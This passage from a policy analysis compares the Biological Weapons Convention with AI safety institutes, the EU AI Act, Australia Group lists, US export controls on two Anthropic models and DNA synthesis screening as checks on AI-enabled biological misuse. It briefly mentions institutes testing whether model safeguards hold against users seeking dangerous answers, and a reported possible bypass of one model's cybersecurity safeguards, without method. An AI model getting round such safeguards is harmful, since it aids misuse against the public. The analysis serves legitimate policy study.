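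Nelson also proposes counting cloud computing and secure online access to models as assistance under Article X. This deserves more attention than the code. Scientists in poorer countries could use an advanced design tool without its owner publishing the weights, and the owner could still refuse dangerous requests. Richer countries would also be keeping part of their promise to share technology, though the recipients might object that a foreign company could cut them off at any time.

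Geoffrey Otim, another of the UNIDIR experts, goes further and suggests an AI safety framework aligned with the Convention. It would harmonise safety filters, access rules for different levels of risk, developers' responsibilities and audits, and would help countries in the Global South to use the safeguarded tools. The framework would provide the guidance that governments lack in case B, but the proposal names no body to write or enforce the rules. Sana Zakaria, the third expert, asks only that the planned science and technology mechanism share its findings on AI design tools promptly, so that governments can find gaps in their national systems.

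Giordano proposes a standing forum linked to the Convention but not constrained by it. Companies, universities, funders and journals would use it to develop norms for reviewing risky research and to coordinate incident reporting. UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit already do something similar on a small scale with events such as those in August 2026. A separate forum could keep working when a government blocks a meeting of the Convention, and it would include people who build AI models. It could not compel a company to follow its advice, so governments would still have to turn the important parts into law.

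*Position*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, calls for a new international framework to control access to the most powerful design tools. An international registry would classify models by risk, and only vetted users could use the most capable ones. The paper also proposes an international reserve to ensure equitable access during health emergencies, which might make the restrictions more acceptable to countries without leading AI companies.

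This proposal addresses case B most directly, since it is based on what a model can do. It is less convincing on the danger the paper stresses, a sophisticated state adversary, because such a state is best able to train its own model. Access controls would do more to stop individuals and small groups, but only for tools that developers have not already published. The registry might still be useful under existing law, because if governments accepted it as a multilateral arrangement, the tools it covered could become "related materials" under Resolution 1540, which every UN member would then have to control.

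In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (2026), Goldsmith proposes starting with the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Goldsmith argues that open models endanger every country, so the two share an interest in managing them even while they compete. Goldsmith recommends that the United States monitor online forums for signs of people working together on harmful models and not rule out exchanging intelligence with China. Goldsmith also recommends that the United States develop standards with its allies for screening work on dangerous agents in private laboratories, and seek China's cooperation.

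An agreement between two governments would be easier to reach than one among 190, and it would cover many of the most important developers. But rivals seem unlikely to begin by sharing intelligence, since each would reveal something about what it can detect. Neither recommendation would require a developer to test a model before publishing its weights. Monitoring might catch somebody misusing a published model, but by then other people would have copies.

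## How AI safety institutes, export controls and DNA synthesis screening compare

The Convention gives governments little guidance on a company that publishes a capable biological model for peaceful research (case B). AI safety institutes, export controls and DNA synthesis screening deal more directly with AI models, or with the materials needed to act on a model's output. A fair comparison must also include a secret state programme (case A) and a private person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon (case C).

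### AI safety institutes

The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Both test AI models for biological risk. Testers can ask a model questions that normally take an expert to answer, have it plan or troubleshoot laboratory work, and check whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get a dangerous answer. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in biology and other areas before release.

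AI safety institutes work much more directly with AI models than the Convention's four-person secretariat could. They can also write new tests as soon as a new model appears, without asking other governments.

But neither institute can block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. Companies give access voluntarily, and a finding that a model is dangerous is only advice. A company that ignored it might face bad publicity or pressure from ministers, but the finding itself carries no penalty. Several other countries, including Japan, Singapore and Canada, also have institutes. An international network of such bodies began in 2024 with nine countries and the EU, but without China.

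AI safety institutes probably help most with case C, because if testers find that a chatbot's safeguards fail, its owner can repair them for every user at once. They help with case B only if the developer comes to them before publishing. Many developers of biological design tools are university groups that have no agreement with an institute, and no institute could test more than a fraction of the AI-enabled biological tools now available.

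### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union has given its regulators the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and require developers to reduce serious risks. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, order its withdrawal, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble includes lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks of the most capable models.

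These powers come with a duty for the chatbot's owner in case C to assess and reduce the risk, whereas the Convention's Article IV leaves such duties to each government. The owner's duty also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe.

The Act is less useful in case B. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, and an order to withdraw a model can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Commission's powers apply to general-purpose models, so they probably don't cover a tool trained only on protein or genome sequences.

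### The Australia Group's lists

Export controls are the oldest of these instruments. For biology, their main reference is the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of exporting countries formed in 1985. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, biological agents, equipment and related technology that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. The group has 42 participating countries plus the European Union, according to the chair's statement from its June 2026 meeting (Australia Group, 2026). China and Russia are not members.

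The lists take effect through national law. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, explain that exporters, including universities, need a licence to transfer a listed item and must keep records and know their customers. Governments can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or what they plan to do. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence and how to enforce its rules.

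Many countries outside the group use its lists, which makes its limited membership less of a problem. But formal adherence has grown slowly. Albania and Montenegro declared adherence in 2025, the first countries to do so since Kazakhstan in 2015. The lists also add to the dispute over Article X, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prevent proliferation without infringing the right to peaceful exchange.

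Smith and colleagues treat the lists as practical detail for existing duties under the Convention's Article III and Security Council Resolution 1540. On that view, export controls help carry out the Convention, so it makes little sense to present them as a replacement for it. The two bodies are already in contact, and in June the head of the Convention's Implementation Support Unit briefed the Australia Group on the Working Group's planned mechanisms.

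The Australia Group has so far done little about AI. In June its members discussed the technology and "noted both its benefits and risks", but the chair's statement announced no control on AI models. The group could move faster than the Convention, since its members meet every year and experts meet once more in between. Listing a biological design tool might also have effects well beyond the membership, because the tool would then arguably fall under Resolution 1540's duty to control "related materials".

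Writing the entry would be hard because a control list defines items by technical parameters, and developers can change a model many times a year. Smith and colleagues report that the AI assistants some exporters use to classify products have particular trouble with software and technology still in development. The American government's first attempt to control access to an AI model showed why even a well-written entry would do little about a design tool that anyone can download.

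### The American controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its language models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. The controls ended on 30 June.

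According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards on certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's account did not give biology as a ground. The government did not publish the order when it issued it, but Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The episode is therefore useful evidence about whether export controls work on AI models, but it does little to show that the US government would use them against biological risk.

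The export control order took effect quickly. Anthropic had released Fable 5 that same week, received the order on Friday afternoon and had taken the models offline by that night. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* called the order the US government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. The Department of Commerce used its export powers to restrict access, which its own testing centre has no authority to do.

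Critics doubt that such controls can hold for long. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Customs officers can stop a fermenter at a border, but a file can cross in seconds. The June order took effect because Anthropic runs both models on its own servers and could cut off access. Khawam stresses that developers lose this control once they publish a model's weights, although he thinks export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. If the company in case B had already published its model's weights, a similar order would have come too late.

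The order was also a blunt response to case C, because it sorted users by nationality. It would have let an American planning an attack keep using the models while barring a foreign scientist working on a vaccine. In practice, Anthropic couldn't distinguish American users from foreign ones, so it cut off both. A control designed to prevent biological misuse would need to be based on what a user asks for and why.

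### The American policy on DNA synthesis screening

DNA synthesis screening takes effect later, when somebody tries to turn a digital sequence into physical genetic material. Biosecurity specialists like it mainly because it applies regardless of which AI model the customer used or whether the model's weights are public.

Scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and private companies developed the first screening software in the following years. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

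Under the new U.S. policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that, to qualify, a supplier must screen orders with software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers and their screening software itself, whereas suppliers previously attested to their own compliance. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

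A researcher who breaks these rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole university. The Convention has no comparable penalty for a government that fails to submit its yearly report, let alone for a laboratory.

The largest gap is that privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. The person in case C is quite likely to be one of these uncovered buyers, since someone planning an attack has no particular reason to apply for a federal grant. Many suppliers may decide to screen every customer because running one system is simpler, but NTI notes that nothing requires this and that suppliers with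 only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

Three American scientists welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but criticised its vague wording on some key points and its restriction to federally funded researchers. He also predicted a heavy workload for university biosafety officers.

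Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the screening policy applies only in the United States and concentrates on synthetic DNA, although there are other ways to alter or obtain a pathogen. It also covers newly sold benchtop machines but only encourages manufacturers to take back old ones. Gronvall supports screening as one measure among several and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic whatever its cause.

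Gronvall's last point is hard to answer, but it applies to every instrument here, including the Convention. Endy's doubt about funding is more specific to screening and could be more damaging, because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Without NIST's tests, the system would have to rely on suppliers' own assurances.

AI may also make screening less reliable over time. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, has called the November policy a big step forward. Yet Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, concede that recent technical advances, including more capable AI agents, have forced changes to Sentinel's strategy. They are optimistic about better screening software, but would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. This admission is significant because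 their programme depends on screening. It also makes the policy's four-year review cycle look slow, although an administration can revise the policy sooner.

Congress could close the funding gap. NTI wants it to combine two bipartisan bills into a law that covers every supplier, with binding rules that the Department of Commerce would review every two years. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that calls for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a post by one of the letter's organisers. The AI companies have an interest in supporting this safeguard because it places most of the work on another industry, but that doesn't make it a bad one.

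### Screening in other countries

Other governments are further behind. The UK published detailed screening guidance in 2024, but compliance is voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory for anyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. The EU is expected to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would also make screening compulsory, but it has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have large markets but no national screening policy, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

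Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. This figure probably understates how much screening takes place, because some of the other suppliers may screen without advertising it and because it counts companies rather than orders. But interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers met little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to missing rules, cost and unclear requirements, and seldom to opposition.

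Mehta and Hopkins think American purchasing power could narrow the gap without a treaty. Buyers in the United States make about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. If the US required screening for all synthetic DNA sold there, a foreign supplier would have to screen or give up its largest market. They estimate that this could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders. No government would need to negotiate with another, and no single state could block the result the way Russia and others have in Geneva.

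This is the strongest argument for going around the Convention, and there is some evidence that commercial incentives work across borders. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry consortium and attest that they follow its screening standards. But Mehta and Hopkins wrote before the November policy, which covers only federally funded buyers and so applies to a smaller part of the American market. A foreign supplier could also screen only its American orders, unless the law required otherwise, and a supplier that sells nothing to the United States would face no pressure. The estimate of half therefore better describes what a much broader law might achieve.

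### State programmes and dependence on a few countries

None of these instruments would do much to expose a secret state programme. A government can train its own model or download an open one, and it can make DNA in its own laboratories. It also controls the officials who would enforce the rules. A British AI safety institute tests companies' models but has no mandate to inspect a British defence laboratory, and neither does an export licensing office or a DNA regulator. The Convention can't verify what governments do either, but it forbids such a programme and gives other states a legal basis to complain.

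Export controls are a partial exception. Members of the Australia Group discussed proliferation in Russia, Iran and North Korea in June. Refusing to sell equipment can delay a government that can't make its own, but it will delay a country with a large biotechnology industry much less.

Dependence on a few countries and firms has advantages as well as drawbacks. In the United States, the Department of Commerce houses the AI testing centre, issues export controls on AI models, and sets the standards for DNA screening through NIST. Nearly all independent screening companies are also American, according to Mehta and Hopkins. This concentration partly explains why the instruments can work quickly, since one department can act without the agreement of 188 other countries. But one election or budget can also undo them. When President Trump withdrew his predecessor's AI order in 2025, the legal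 standing of the DNA screening framework based on it came into question.

Enforcement is another weak point. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes DNA synthesis controls and export controls as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that governments lack the enforcement capacity to keep up as technical barriers fall. A poorer country copying the American system would need to build that capacity too. The assistance promised under Article X of the Convention could help, if States Parties can agree to pay for it.

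| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it checks | What happens on a breach | How fast it can change | Cases it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | States Parties; private people only through national law | Nothing routinely | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Main decisions about every five years, by consensus | Forbids A; reaches C through criminal law; leaves B to governments |
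| UK and US AI safety institutes | Nobody; companies take part voluntarily | Models' abilities and safeguards | No penalty | With each new model | C; B if the developer asks for tests before publishing |
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | Developers' risk management and the models themselves | Fines, restriction or withdrawal | The Commission can act on a model at any time; new legislation takes years | C; B only for general-purpose models |
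| Australia Group lists | Exporters, through national law | Transfers of listed items | National penalties | Yearly | A, by delaying programmes that need imports; B only if members list AI tools |
| US controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Users' nationality | Penalties under US export law | Within a day | C incidentally; the reported ground was cybersecurity |
| US DNA synthesis screening policy | Federally funded researchers, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Orders and customers | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Review at least every four years | C, and misuse of a model published in B, where the buyer or supplier is covered |
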